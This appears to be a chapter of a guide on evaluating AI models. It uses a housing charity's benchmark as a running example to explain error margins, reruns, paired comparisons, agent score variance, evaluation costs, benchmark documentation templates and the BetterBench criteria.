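AITE is still very small. It opened with three tests, on quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, and results from one model. NIST hopes to have hundreds eventually, but gives no dates for its four phases of growth. It warns in its *FAQs* that results on so few tasks shouldn't be expected to carry over to new ones. The housing charity could offer its unpublished items, but in the first phase NIST will accept only a very limited number of new tests, and it chooses them partly by how easy they are to add.

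## How many runs a score needs, and what they cost

Suppose the housing charity's 300 items are sound, no model has seen them, and a new model answers 240 of them correctly, or 80%. The score still depends partly on luck. The charity drew its items at random from last year's enquiries, and another draw might have been slightly easier or harder. The model's answers also vary between runs, so it might get 243 items right on a second run.

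Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how these two kinds of luck combine. The variance of a score measures how widely it would scatter if the charity could repeat the whole exercise many times. It is

Var(score) = (B + W/k) / n

where n is the number of items and k is the number of runs. B is the between-item variance, which is large if the model finds some items much easier than others. W is the within-item variance, which is large if the model often gets an item right on one run and wrong on the next.

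Real models fall somewhere between two extremes. A perfectly consistent model might get the same 80% of items right on every run, which gives B = 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and W = 0. An inconsistent model might have an 80% chance of getting any item right on each run, which gives B = 0 and W = 0.16. Ten runs of the inconsistent model are as informative as one run on ten times as many items. Ten runs of the consistent model all give the same answers, so nine of them waste money.

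### More items or more runs

With a single run, only the sum B + W matters. For items marked right or wrong, this sum is p(1 − p), where p is the share correct, so at 80% it is 0.16. The standard error is the square root of the score's variance. The range within 1.96 standard errors of the score is a 95% confidence interval, and ranges calculated this way contain the true value about 95 times in 100. With 500 items, the standard error is √(0.16/500), or 1.8 points, and the margin is 3.5 points either way. With 50 items, the margin is 11 points, so a model that scores 80% might have a true score of 69% or 91%.

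The next table shows how much reruns help if B and W are both 0.08. An even split is realistic for at least one coding agent. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran the agent ten times on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. The agent averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. That implies W = 500 × 0.015², or about 0.11, half of the total of 0.23.

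| Items | Runs | Answers in total | Margin at 80% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | ±11.1 points |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | ±8.2 points |
| 50 | unlimited | unlimited | ±7.8 points |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | ±4.5 points |
| 300 | 4 | 1,200 | ±3.6 points |
| 300 | unlimited | unlimited | ±3.2 points |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | ±3.5 points |

Running 50 items ten times takes as many answers as running 500 items once, but leaves a margin of error more than twice as wide. With only 50 items, the margin stays at or above 7.8 points however many times they are rerun.

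A few reruns are still much less work for the charity than writing new items. Three extra runs narrow its margin from 4.5 to 3.6 points. The same improvement would require 180 new items, which would take its lawyers 90 hours at half an hour each. Runs after the fourth narrow the margin very little, so the charity has to write new items if it wants a smaller one.

These formulas assume that the items are independent. If the charity wrote three questions about each of 100 tenants, a model that misunderstood one tenant's situation would probably get all three wrong, so the score would be less precise than one from 300 independent items. Miller measured this effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The usual formula gave a standard error of 0.44, but the correct one, which groups questions by passage, gave 1.34. On MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics problems in several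 languages, the correct standard error was almost double the usual one.

Published margins may often be too narrow for reasons like this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If so, the true margins are 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as the reported ones. Even a correct margin accounts only for chance variation, not for faults such as a wrong answer key.

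### These questions, or questions like them?

Between-item variance matters because the charity wants to know how a model will handle next year's tenants; it could ignore this variance if it cared only about these 300 items. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which NIST published in February 2026 as AI 800-3, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues name the two quantities that Freiesleben and Zezulka distinguished: benchmark accuracy, on the fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy, on all the questions that could have been in it. The stubborn model's benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, but its generalized accuracy on the charity's test is 80%, give or take 4.5 points.

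Most evaluators report one number without saying which of the two it estimates. This can mislead people who compare models. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer could then truthfully say that its model beats a rival on a benchmark, and a customer who expected it to do better on similar questions could be wrong.

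Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (198 hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard, and Global-MMLU Lite, which covers many languages. They analysed the answers with generalized linear mixed models, a standard tool in other sciences that few AI evaluators use. Like the item response models that Kearns and Ai2 used, a mixed model estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty. It treats the difficulties as random draws from a wider population, so evaluators can draw inferences about other questions from that population. It also uses all 22 models' answers to estimate how hard each question is, so its margins for generalized accuracy were narrower than those from simple averages. The method requires extra assumptions, for instance about how the difficulties are distributed, and evaluators can check some of these against the data.

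The method also shows whether to add more questions or more runs. The models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about tables of penguins and the other about whether logical arguments are valid. On the penguin task, they answered each question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than others. On the logic task, more of the variation came from inconsistent answers to the same question. An evaluator who wants a more reliable score should therefore add questions to the penguin task and rerun the logic task more times.

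The question writers' difficulty labels on GPQA-Diamond were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models, which should concern benchmark authors who balance their tests by difficulty. The charity's lawyers may be just as bad at predicting which tenancy disputes will be difficult for a model.

### Comparing two models

The charity will usually want to know which of two models is better. Suppose model A gets 80% on the charity's 300 items and model B gets 76%. If the charity treats the two scores as unrelated, it adds their variances, and the margin of error on the 4-point gap is 6.6 points, so the gap could easily be luck.

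But both models answered the same items, so the charity can compare them item by item. Suppose they agree on 272 items. On the other 28, A alone is right 20 times and B alone is right 8 times. The variance of the difference is 28/300 − 0.04², or 0.092, and the margin on the gap is 1.96 × √(0.092/300), or 3.4 points. A's 4-point lead is larger than that, so it is probably real, and the charity has spent nothing extra. Statisticians call this a paired comparison. It works because the draw of items affects both models in much the same way. If the charity happens to draw many hard eviction cases, both scores fall and the difference between them barely changes.

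In an invented example by Miller, one model leads another on two of three benchmarks, by 3.1 and 2.7 points, and trails by 2.5 points on the third. In a paired analysis, only the 2.5-point deficit is significant, because that benchmark has 5,000 questions. The two leads could be chance, though most readers would pick that model as the winner.

Models A and B agree more often than most pairs do. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, with one answer per question, the paired margin on the gap between two models is typically about the same as the ordinary margin on one model's score. Readers can therefore estimate whether a leaderboard gap could be chance without seeing the individual answers. On a 500-item benchmark where the leaders score about 80%, a lead of less than 3.5 points may well be chance.

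Wang's measurements also show that reruns help more when comparing models than when scoring one. Pairing two models' results on each item removes most of the variation between items, leaving mostly variation between runs, which reruns can average away. HumanEval, a programming test, has only 164 problems. For two models that score about 50%, an unpaired comparison needs a gap of 11 points to be significant. Either pairing or averaging many runs lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. The charity should therefore pay for reruns to choose between two similar models, and for more items to find out whether the better one is good enough for tenants.

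A benchmark author can calculate beforehand how many questions a test needs. Under assumptions that Miller considers reasonable, it needs 969 independent questions to detect a true gap of 3 points 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. That calculation leaves out run-to-run variation. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions and more variation, the smallest gap that can be reliably detected with one run per model is 13.2 points. Ten runs lower that to 7.5 points, and by the same formula even unlimited runs would lower it only to 6.6.

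None of this requires new statistics. *evalci* (2026), which presents free software for such comparisons, says that every routine in it is decades old. But an evaluator needs each model's result on every item, because averages don't show where two models disagreed.

### Why agents vary more

A model that takes fifty steps to fix a program has many chances to do something different on each attempt, so its score can vary between identical runs. Bjarnason and colleagues recorded 60,000 attempts at the problems in SWE-bench Verified. They used three open models, each with two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) and two temperature settings, and ran every combination ten times. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. A developer who ran an agent once before and once after a change could therefore report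 a 3-point improvement even if the change had no effect.

They traced some of these differences to their origin. In two runs on a Django problem, a model wrote the same first 93 tokens, then "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. After "Let me search", it looked in only one file and inserted its code in the wrong place. After "Let me check", it looked through a whole folder, found the right place and solved the problem.

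Both of those runs were at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove the randomness from a model's choice of words. In practice, runs can still differ, because the chips' rounding errors depend on how they divide up the work and what else they are processing. Temperature 0 can also change the score, as with one model that solved 31.4% of the problems at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. Miller advises evaluators not to lower the temperature to get steadier scores, because the model may then just repeat the same errors, which reruns can't average out.

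Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the typical level of variation, detecting a 5-point improvement takes two runs of each agent, a 2-point improvement takes nine, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. These figures apply to performance on the benchmark's 500 problems. An evaluator who wants to claim that one agent is better at programming in general also has to allow for the choice of problems, which more runs don't address.

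Reruns can also show how consistent an agent is, which an average score hides. One agent solved 34.4% of the problems on a typical attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% all five times. A programmer who can test each attempt and discard the failures cares about the 52.9%, but a tenant who asks one question and can't tell whether the answer is right benefits more from the kind of consistency that the 15.5% measures. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends running each task several times (the researchers use five runs) and adds that an agent that always fails the same tasks is easier to manage than one that fails different tasks each time. Users can keep the first agent away from the tasks it can't do.

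### When two evaluators disagree

Much of the difference between published scores comes from how evaluators run the test. Even for GPQA-Diamond, a simple benchmark of four-option questions, Epoch AI found that four popular harnesses word the instructions differently and set the temperature at 0, 0.5 or 1. When it tried different prompts and temperatures on one open model, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With 198 questions, chance alone could produce that range, and Epoch AI saw similar variation when it kept the settings the same.

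The scaffold matters much more on agent benchmarks. Changing it moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model, by up to 15. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found that on Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites, Anthropic's Claude models did better with one scaffold and OpenAI's models with another, so the choice of scaffold can decide which company comes first. Epoch AI suggests using one standard scaffold to compare models, and each developer's best product to find the most a model can do.

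Evaluators usually access a model through a company that runs it, and this adds faults that look like the model's own. Epoch AI tested several open models through different providers. Some providers refused requests when they were busy, cut answers short or returned nothing. One didn't receive the setting for how much the model should reason, so its results were the same at all three levels. These problems were worst with newer models, which independent evaluators want to test in the first days after release. For the same model, the developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and the common standard one.

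Providers also change models without telling anyone. Kapoor and colleagues found that some swap the model behind an unchanged name. To catch such changes, *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) ran about a hundred everyday tests on leading models daily for two weeks in August 2026. The top three models often swapped places. But with so few tests, and assuming the same even split as in the table above, chance alone could move an 80% score by five points between runs, so the models might have swapped places even if none of them had changed. Running the complete benchmark five times on the same day would show how much scores normally vary, and would cost under $250, at less than $50 a run.

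To check a reported result, an evaluator has to rerun the test under controlled conditions. Suppose a developer reports 72% on SWE-bench Verified and an outsider gets 63%. The outsider suspects the scaffold, the provider or the prompt, so they run the original set-up and three others, each with one of these changed. This would isolate the cause if one of them is responsible for most of the gap. By Bjarnason and colleagues' figures, a difference of 5 points or more needs two runs of each set-up, or eight in total. A 2-point difference would need nine runs of each, or 36. Explaining a large gap is therefore fairly cheap, but explaining a small one is often not worth the expense. The outsider also has to know the developer's settings, which many published results leave out.

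### What a run costs

The charity can afford almost any number of runs. If each answer is 1,000 tokens and the model costs $10 per million output tokens, as GPT-5 did in 2025, one run of 300 items costs about $3. The four runs the charity needs cost about $12, much less than an hour of a lawyer's time.

Agent benchmarks cost far more. The best public accounts of their prices come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton and elsewhere built to compare agents under the same conditions. They spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks, or $1.84 per attempt. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) later added up the leaderboard's records, which had grown slightly, and got about $46,000 for 242 complete runs, or $190 per run.

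Those averages cover a huge range. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, collected the prices of single evaluations. The last column of the table shows each price multiplied by eight.

| Benchmark | Type of task | One run | Eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench | Data analysis | $0.19–$77 | $1.52–$616 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixing 50 software problems | $4–$1,600 | $32–$12,800 |
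| Online Mind2Web | 300 tasks on websites | $5–$1,610 | $40–$12,880 |
| GAIA | Research questions for a general assistant | $7.80–$2,829 | $62–$22,632 |
| MLE-bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 | about $44,000 |
| PaperBench | Reproducing 20 research papers | about $9,500 | about $76,000 |

PaperBench is expensive because an agent has to rebuild each paper's experiments from scratch. Running the agent's model costs about $400 per paper, or $8,000 for all 20. A second model grades the work against thousands of detailed criteria for another $1,320, and most of the remaining cost is for renting GPUs. Another version skips running the code, which roughly halves the cost but provides no evidence that the code works.

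Paying more doesn't reliably produce a better score. The same article cites a $22,000 comparison in which the most expensive agent set-up cost 33 times as much as the cheapest on identical tasks. On Online Mind2Web, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while another cost $171 and scored 42%. Kapoor and colleagues also found that making a model reason more didn't raise its score in 21 of 36 cases.

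HAL's team was well funded, but it left a gap in its table by not running Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web. It estimated that the run would cost about $20,000, half as much as everything else combined, and tested a cheaper model instead. The team also paid for runs on the airline tasks of τ-bench, but discarded those results after finding in the logs that one scaffold's built-in examples included real test items.

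The $40,000 also excludes staff costs. Kapoor and colleagues say that before they built shared software for the job, preparing a single benchmark could take one person a week. At 40 hours a week and an assumed $100 an hour, nine benchmarks would cost $36,000 in labour, nearly as much as the computing. Running the tasks one after another could take weeks more, but their software spreads them over hundreds of rented machines and finishes in hours.

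Almost all of these prices are for one run. The Hugging Face article estimates that a statistically credible version of HAL, with eight runs of every model on every benchmark, would cost about $320,000. For some benchmarks, that would be a poor use of the money. SWE-bench Verified Mini has only 50 of the full benchmark's 500 problems. With the even split assumed earlier, eight runs of those 50 give a margin of 8.3 points for an agent that scores 80%. One run on 400 different problems would take the same number of attempts and give a margin of 3.9 points. Repeating every run makes sense for measuring whether agents are consistent, or for benchmarks that have no more items to add.

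Small improvements are the most expensive to confirm. To detect a 1-point difference between two agents on SWE-bench Verified, an evaluator would need to run each one 36 times on 500 problems, for a total of 36,000 attempts. This would cost about $66,000 at HAL's average price per attempt. Detecting a 2-point difference would cost about $17,000. Evaluators can sometimes save money by testing on a well-chosen part of a benchmark, but this works less well for agent tasks than for short questions.

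### Getting cheaper and more expensive at once

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching any given score on three benchmarks fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. The benchmarks were GPQA-Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and a mathematics test based on the AIME competition. The paper combined benchmark results from Epoch AI with historical AI model prices from April 2024 to November 2025.

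Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Both trends are possible because the best models are larger and reason at greater length. If the price of computing falls by 90% but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much computing, the record score costs ten times as much.

*GardenBench* cites the 3-to-18-fold growth as the rising cost of benchmarking leading models, which is fair if "leading" means record-setting, but the growth doesn't apply to evaluation in general. Across all the models in Gundlach and colleagues' data, the average cost of running SWE-bench Verified stayed roughly constant, although some models now cost thousands of dollars to test. The record trend also rests on very few models, with seven record-setters for GPQA-Diamond and five for each of the other two tests. The data for SWE-bench Verified are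 so sparse that they are consistent with no fall in the price of a given score.

Other estimates of the fall are much larger. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimates 9 to 900 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues think their own figure is lower partly because they count the cost of a whole benchmark run, whereas the price per token doesn't reflect that newer models use many more tokens. An evaluator's budget depends on the cost of the whole run.

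If these trends, which were measured on other benchmarks, also held for GAIA, the performance that cost $2,829 in its most expensive run would cost between $283 and $566 a year later. But testing the new record-holder would cost between $8,500 and $51,000. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite a recent cost in that range, $26,000 for testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its most efficient reasoning setting on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles.

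Benchmark authors who want to find faulty items or estimate difficulty need answers from many models, but most of those models can be old and cheap, so this part of validation should get cheaper every year. Someone who wants to check a developer's claims in the week of a release has to pay the new model's full price, and has to pay for several runs if the claim is about a difference of a few points.

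Cottier estimates that thorough and timely testing of new abilities may cost millions of dollars a year. Soon after an ability first appears in an expensive model, it becomes cheap enough for almost anyone to use. If evaluators wait until they can afford to test it, people who want to use it for harm will be able to afford it too.

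## Documenting a benchmark and its results

The housing charity now has 300 checked items and scores for several models. If it puts only "Model A: 80%" on its website, a council that wants a chatbot for its tenants can't tell which version of the items the charity used, how it ran the model, or what the 80% is good evidence for.

The council needs three records: a description of the benchmark, an account of each run, and a statement of the conclusions the score supports. The charity writes the description once and updates it when the items change, but it needs a new account for every run. The statement depends on the other two records, because even a sound benchmark supports very little if it is run badly.

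### What the benchmark is

*BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2024) presents a card that describes one benchmark. The card has fields for the benchmark's goal and intended users, the source and size of its data, who labelled the data, how to calculate and interpret the score, known limitations, unsuitable uses, and licences and consent.

Each gap on the card can lead to a particular mistake. If the charity doesn't list unsuitable uses, a letting agency can cite a model's score as proof that it negotiates well with landlords, a skill the charity deliberately left out of its definition. If the charity doesn't name the people who wrote the answer key, readers can't tell whether they were housing lawyers or crowdworkers. One of the ten benchmark users Sokol and colleagues interviewed would not trust anyone from outside chemistry to label a chemistry dataset.

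The template lacks two useful fields, one for a sample question with its answer and one for a version number. Nearly everyone interviewed wanted to see a sample, which is often the quickest way to find out what a test is like. Without a version number, nobody can tell which version of the test a score came from once the charity corrects its deposit question.

Even the benchmark name reported with a score can mislead. In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) trace the claim that GPT-5 scores 99.4% on MATH to the firm Artificial Analysis's results on MATH-500, a much smaller selection of MATH problems. They therefore file every score under five headings: the family of related benchmarks, any larger collection the benchmark belongs to, the benchmark itself, the part of it the evaluator used, and the metric.

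### How the run was done

LLaMA 65B, a model that Meta released in 2023, has two published scores on MMLU, 63.7 and 48.8. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first came from the HELM harness and the second from lm-eval-harness, another popular one. Harnesses word prompts differently and can also read answers differently. One may take the letter the model writes, while another compares the probabilities the model gives to the options. Someone who sees only the two scores might wrongly think that one team had made a mistake or that the model had improved by 15 points.

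The table lists the main fields in an account of a run.

| Missing field | A mistake this can cause |
|---|---|
| Harness | Reading LLaMA 65B's two scores as a change in the model |
| Scaffold | Expecting 77.8% from Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing research, when another scaffold gives 42.2% |
| Temperature and length limit | Repeating the test with other settings and blaming the model for the difference |
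| Company or software serving the model | Blaming the model for answers that a provider cut short |
| Direction of the metric | Taking 0.31 for a poor result on a toxicity test, where lower is better |
| Unit of the metric | Comparing an error per token with an error per word |
| Text of the items | Treating two runs as repeats when they had no item in common |
| The model's raw answers | Taking an empty answer for a wrong one |

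Mistakes about units occur with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. The formula is e^(L/N), where L is the model's total error on the text and N is the text's length, which some programs count in tokens and others in words. With the same total error, Llama-2-7B gets 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. Researchers use perplexity to check whether shrinking a model has damaged it. If they compared the original's 5.47 with the shrunken model's 8.79, they would conclude that shrinking had badly damaged the model, even if its predictions hadn't changed.

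When Batzner and colleagues repeated some of HELM's published runs, they found that their repeat of a test on matching product listings shared no items with the original, although both had 1,000 items with the same identification numbers. The repeat used a newer version of pandas, a data-handling library, which put the listings in a different order before the harness drew its sample. The team noticed the difference because its records include a hash of each item's text.

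In another of the published runs, a model called Pythia scored zero on a reasoning test. Its answers had all begun with a line break, which the harness treated as the signal to stop, so there was nothing to grade. A repeat run with different software produced non-empty answers and scores that were low but above zero. A reader who saw only the original average might have concluded that Pythia couldn't do the task at all.

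### What a reader may conclude

Readers of a benchmark result need to know the margin of error, the known limitations and who ran the test, and they need separate results wherever an average could hide a failure. The developers of OLMo 2, an open model, reported its safety as a single average of 80.6 over six datasets. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas et al., 2025) objects that this doesn't show how the model did on any specific risk, such as toxicity or bias. A model that scored 95 on five of the datasets and 8.6 on the sixth would have the same average.

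Readers can also mistake a description of the training data for a test result. When the Chinese company Alibaba announced its Qwen3 family of models, it said the training data covered 119 languages. Dhar and colleagues checked the benchmarks cited for one of these models and could find tests in only 63 languages. A company that deploys the model in one of the other languages has no score to rely on.

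Known limitations are the hardest part to keep current. The sample card for BBQ, the bias test, lists two limitations, that BBQ covers only some kinds of social bias and that it is written for US English. The card's interpretation section equates higher accuracy with better performance. An employer reading the card would find no warning that BBQ scores largely follow general reasoning, because Ai2 published that result more than a year later. Sokol and colleagues admit that it is unclear who should add such findings to the card. Their public collection of cards depends on volunteers.

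### Six templates

The templates have confusingly similar names, but they describe different things.

| Template | What it describes | Who fills it in | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchmarkCards | One benchmark | Its author, sometimes from a model's draft | Individual runs |
| Auto-BenchmarkCards | One benchmark | Software that reads the paper and data pages | Anything the author never published |
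| Eval Factsheets | One benchmark or other method of evaluation | Its author | Individual runs |
| EvalCards | One model's results on many benchmarks | The model's developer | Each benchmark's design |
| Every Eval Ever | One run | Conversion software, or volunteers who copy published results | The benchmark's purpose and limitations |
| Evaluation Cards | Benchmarks, runs and models together | Software that combines Every Eval Ever with Auto-BenchmarkCards | Decisions that left no public trace |

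A benchmark author doesn't need both BenchmarkCards and Eval Factsheets. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) provides a form with 27 questions, some mandatory and some optional. They cover who made the evaluation, what it measures, where the data came from, how the grading works, and why anyone should trust the result. The questions about trust include how the author checked that the test measures its construct, how scores change with the prompt, and the risk of contamination. BenchmarkCards has more on consent, licences and possible harms, but Eval Factsheets is probably the better choice for validation.

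A completed form can still contain errors. One of the sample factsheets covers MT-Bench, in which a model judges other models' conversations. It lists the benchmark's size as 80 questions, but also calls it a "continuous arena" with regular updates and a weekly leaderboard. That seems to describe Chatbot Arena, a different test from the same research group. Busy authors could make similar mistakes, since even documentation specialists appear to have confused two famous benchmarks.

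Another weakness of EvalCards is that it has no way to record that a prompting method is unknown. The card has one column for zero-shot scores, where the prompt included no worked examples, and another for all other prompting. Dhar and colleagues tried to fill in a card for Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 from public documents, but could not find the metric or the prompting method for any of its 13 benchmark scores. They put all 13 in the second column. Readers will assume that Google used some special prompt, when nobody outside Google knows whether it did. Adding an "unknown" option would fix this.

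### One record, block by block

Every Eval Ever is a format for storing benchmark results as structured text that software can read, and a public collection of results in that format. Each record covers one run of one model and has up to five blocks. Reuel and colleagues reproduce a real record of GPT-4o's run on HELM Capabilities, a set of five benchmarks.

The first block describes the source, listing CRFM, the Stanford centre that runs HELM, as a third party. It also classes the source as "documentation", which means that somebody copied the results from a published page rather than running the test. The record lists HELM as the harness but gives its version as "unknown".

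The second block identifies the model as the November 20, 2024 version of GPT-4o. The date matters because OpenAI released several versions under that name. The field for the company that served the model is "unknown".

The third block should hold the settings, such as the temperature and the maximum length of an answer. This record has none.

The fourth block contains six results, one for each of the five benchmarks and a mean of 0.634. The MMLU-Pro score is 0.713. The record also includes the scale, which runs from 0 to 1 with higher scores being better, and the metric, "COT correct". COT means chain of thought, so the model worked through each question before answering. Evaluation Cards keeps that label so that nobody confuses the score with one from a model that answered straight away. It also tags the mean as a summary so that the software doesn't treat it as a sixth benchmark.

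The optional fifth block, which the GPT-4o record doesn't have, links to a file with every item, the model's answer and its score. An evaluator needs this file to make a paired comparison or to find out whether a model's answers were empty.

The council could learn from this record that an outside group tested a particular version of GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro and got 71.3%, but the council couldn't repeat the test.

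### The audit of June 2026

Reuel and colleagues used their software to check how much of this information is available for public results in general. By June 4, 2026, they had 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, from 30 organisations.

The first check covered the settings needed to repeat a run. For ordinary benchmarks, it required only the temperature and the maximum answer length. For agent benchmarks, it also required the harness, the agent's plan and the limits on its work. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one required setting. No result on an agent benchmark included the plan or the limits. These omissions matter because changing the temperature alone can move an agent's score by several points.

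The collection had results from both developers and outsiders for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. The outsiders' records for these pairs contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none.

However, a setting missing from the record may still have been published elsewhere. The GPT-4o record has no temperature because somebody copied the scores from a summary. HELM's run files include the temperature, and Every Eval Ever has software that can read them. A developer may also give its settings in a footnote that nobody copied. Reuel and colleagues describe the gaps as properties of the public record, but some come from how the collection was put together. The 96.5% figure shows how rarely a reader of such a collection can repeat a result, but it probably overstates how often evaluators keep their settings secret.

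The team scored each benchmark's documentation by how many of 28 fields had any content, and the median was three fields, or 10.7%. Most of the fields come from Auto-BenchmarkCards, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had an automatic card, so the low median isn't good evidence that benchmark authors document almost nothing.

Among the benchmarks with GPT-5 scores, the 64 with an automatic card had an average of 93% of the 28 fields filled, and the rest averaged 11%. Two fields were empty for every benchmark in the collection, so the most any benchmark could have filled was 26, or 93%. The score therefore mostly shows whether the software had produced a card. If the team generated 107 more cards of the same quality, more than half of the benchmarks would have one, and the median would rise from 10.7% to about 93% even if benchmark authors published nothing more. Some benchmarks may lack a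 card because their authors published too little to fill one, but the median can't show how many.

In the collection, 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark had scores from only one party. The collection is incomplete, and its many obscure models lower the share of pairs scored by more than one party. On the popular MMLU-Pro, 41% of models had scores from at least two organisations.

In 94 of the 181 cases (51.9%) where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% of the scale. Chance explains a few of these gaps. Under the assumptions of the previous section, two identical runs of a model that scores 80% on a 198-question test would differ by more than 5 points about 8% of the time. Mistakes in matching may explain others. In the team's check, its software correctly recognised benchmarks under their various names 77.4% of the time. In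 one of the paper's examples, Hugging Face reported a score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, and the nonprofit Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 is a family of models with 1 to 90 billion parameters, so the two may have tested different models.

The number of conflicts found depends on the method. For MMLU-Pro, the paper's text lists six models with conflicting scores, while a screenshot of the tool shows 82 out of 172. Conflicts seem common enough to check for, but these counts don't show that half of all scores are wrong.

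### Is the paperwork too much to ask?

Reuel and colleagues argue that forms and checklists take a lot of thought and make teams repeat work they have already done for a model's release documents, and that few people have used this kind of documentation in the past. Official guidance that relies on such forms may also go largely unused. Their own project and Every Eval Ever try to collect the information without requiring anyone to fill in a complete form.

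One way to collect benchmark results is to accept partial records. Every Eval Ever requires only a few fields, so it can include thousands of old results that a stricter format would exclude. Other researchers can then reuse those results without paying to run the models again. But this leniency also leaves many records incomplete. Averaged across the collection's 31 source formats, only 23% of results include the temperature. The company or service that ran the model is missing or "unknown" in 98% of all rows.

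Converters are a better way to record the settings. A harness already logs each run, and a converter turns that log into a record. Batzner and colleagues provide converters for HELM, lm-eval-harness and Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's harness. An evaluator who uses one of these can document a run with a short command, without the risk of mistyping a setting such as the temperature. Groups that use their own scripts have to write a converter first.

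Software can use published papers to draft the card describing a benchmark. Sokol and colleagues had GPT-4o mini draft 100 cards and sent them to the benchmarks' authors. Of the 25 who replied, only ten said that everything was right or needed minor clarification. The others reported errors including wrong dataset sizes, wrong links, and confusion over whether people or models had labelled the data. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes. Auto-BenchmarkCards also compares each draft with its sources and flags doubtful statements. That check can catch false statements, but it can't detect whether the draft omits the most important limitation.

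Software can't recover decisions that nobody recorded. Suppose the charity dropped 40 items because its lawyers couldn't agree on the answers, and excluded letter-writing because it had no money to grade letters. Both decisions affect what the score means, since the remaining items may be easier than real enquiries. Neither will be in any log, so readers will learn of them only if the charity reports them in its paper. Evaluation Cards deliberately leaves out most decisions of this kind, because collecting them would bring back the burden of documentation. It also has no separate field for how the author guarded against contamination. A benchmark can therefore score 93% for completeness with very little evidence that it is valid, and Reuel and colleagues warn that developers may present high completeness as a sign of quality.

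Timings would help to settle how heavy the burden is, but they are hard to find. Dhar and colleagues list the effort of reporting among what future studies should measure. If the charity took five minutes a question, it would need roughly two and a quarter hours to answer the 27 questions in Eval Factsheets, compared with the 75 hours its lawyers spent reviewing the items. An author who has done the work can write the answers quickly, and stating that something was not tested takes even less time.

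An evaluator who tests 100 models on ten benchmarks has 1,000 runs to document. At ten minutes each, typing in the records by hand would take 167 hours and introduce many errors. The complaint about paperwork is convincing for records of runs, which software can mostly produce automatically. It is much weaker for the description of a benchmark, which an author writes once and which contains the reasons and limitations that only the author knows.

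## What standards ask, and of whom

A council about to buy a chatbot that scored well on the housing charity's benchmark might ask the charity whether the benchmark meets the relevant standard, but no single standard exists. Researchers, conferences, a US agency and the European Union have all published demands of some kind, which differ in whom they address and in the consequences of ignoring them.

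Most of these demands are voluntary guidance, with no penalty for ignoring them. Conferences can reject papers that don't meet their conditions for publication. The EU's AI Act legally requires companies that develop the most powerful models to evaluate them, but it places no such duty on people who write benchmarks. The charity would break none of these rules if it put its 300 items online with a wrong answer key and no explanation of what they measure.

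### Before release: the BetterBench criteria

*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed list of what benchmark authors should do. Its 46 criteria draw on the literature and on interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, researchers and other people who make or use benchmarks. Fourteen criteria concern design, 11 implementation, 18 documentation and 3 maintenance. For example, authors should involve experts in the subject, report what score random guessing would get, publish the evaluation code and name somebody to contact.

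The team then scored 24 benchmarks. A benchmark got 15 points for fully meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 for mentioning it without meeting it, and 0 otherwise. The team considered an average of 10 reasonably good. The benchmarks averaged 10.7 for design, 10.1 for documentation and 9.7 for maintenance, but only 6.1 for implementation. Seventeen of the 24 had no easy way to reproduce their published results, and 14 reported neither repeated runs nor any measure of uncertainty.

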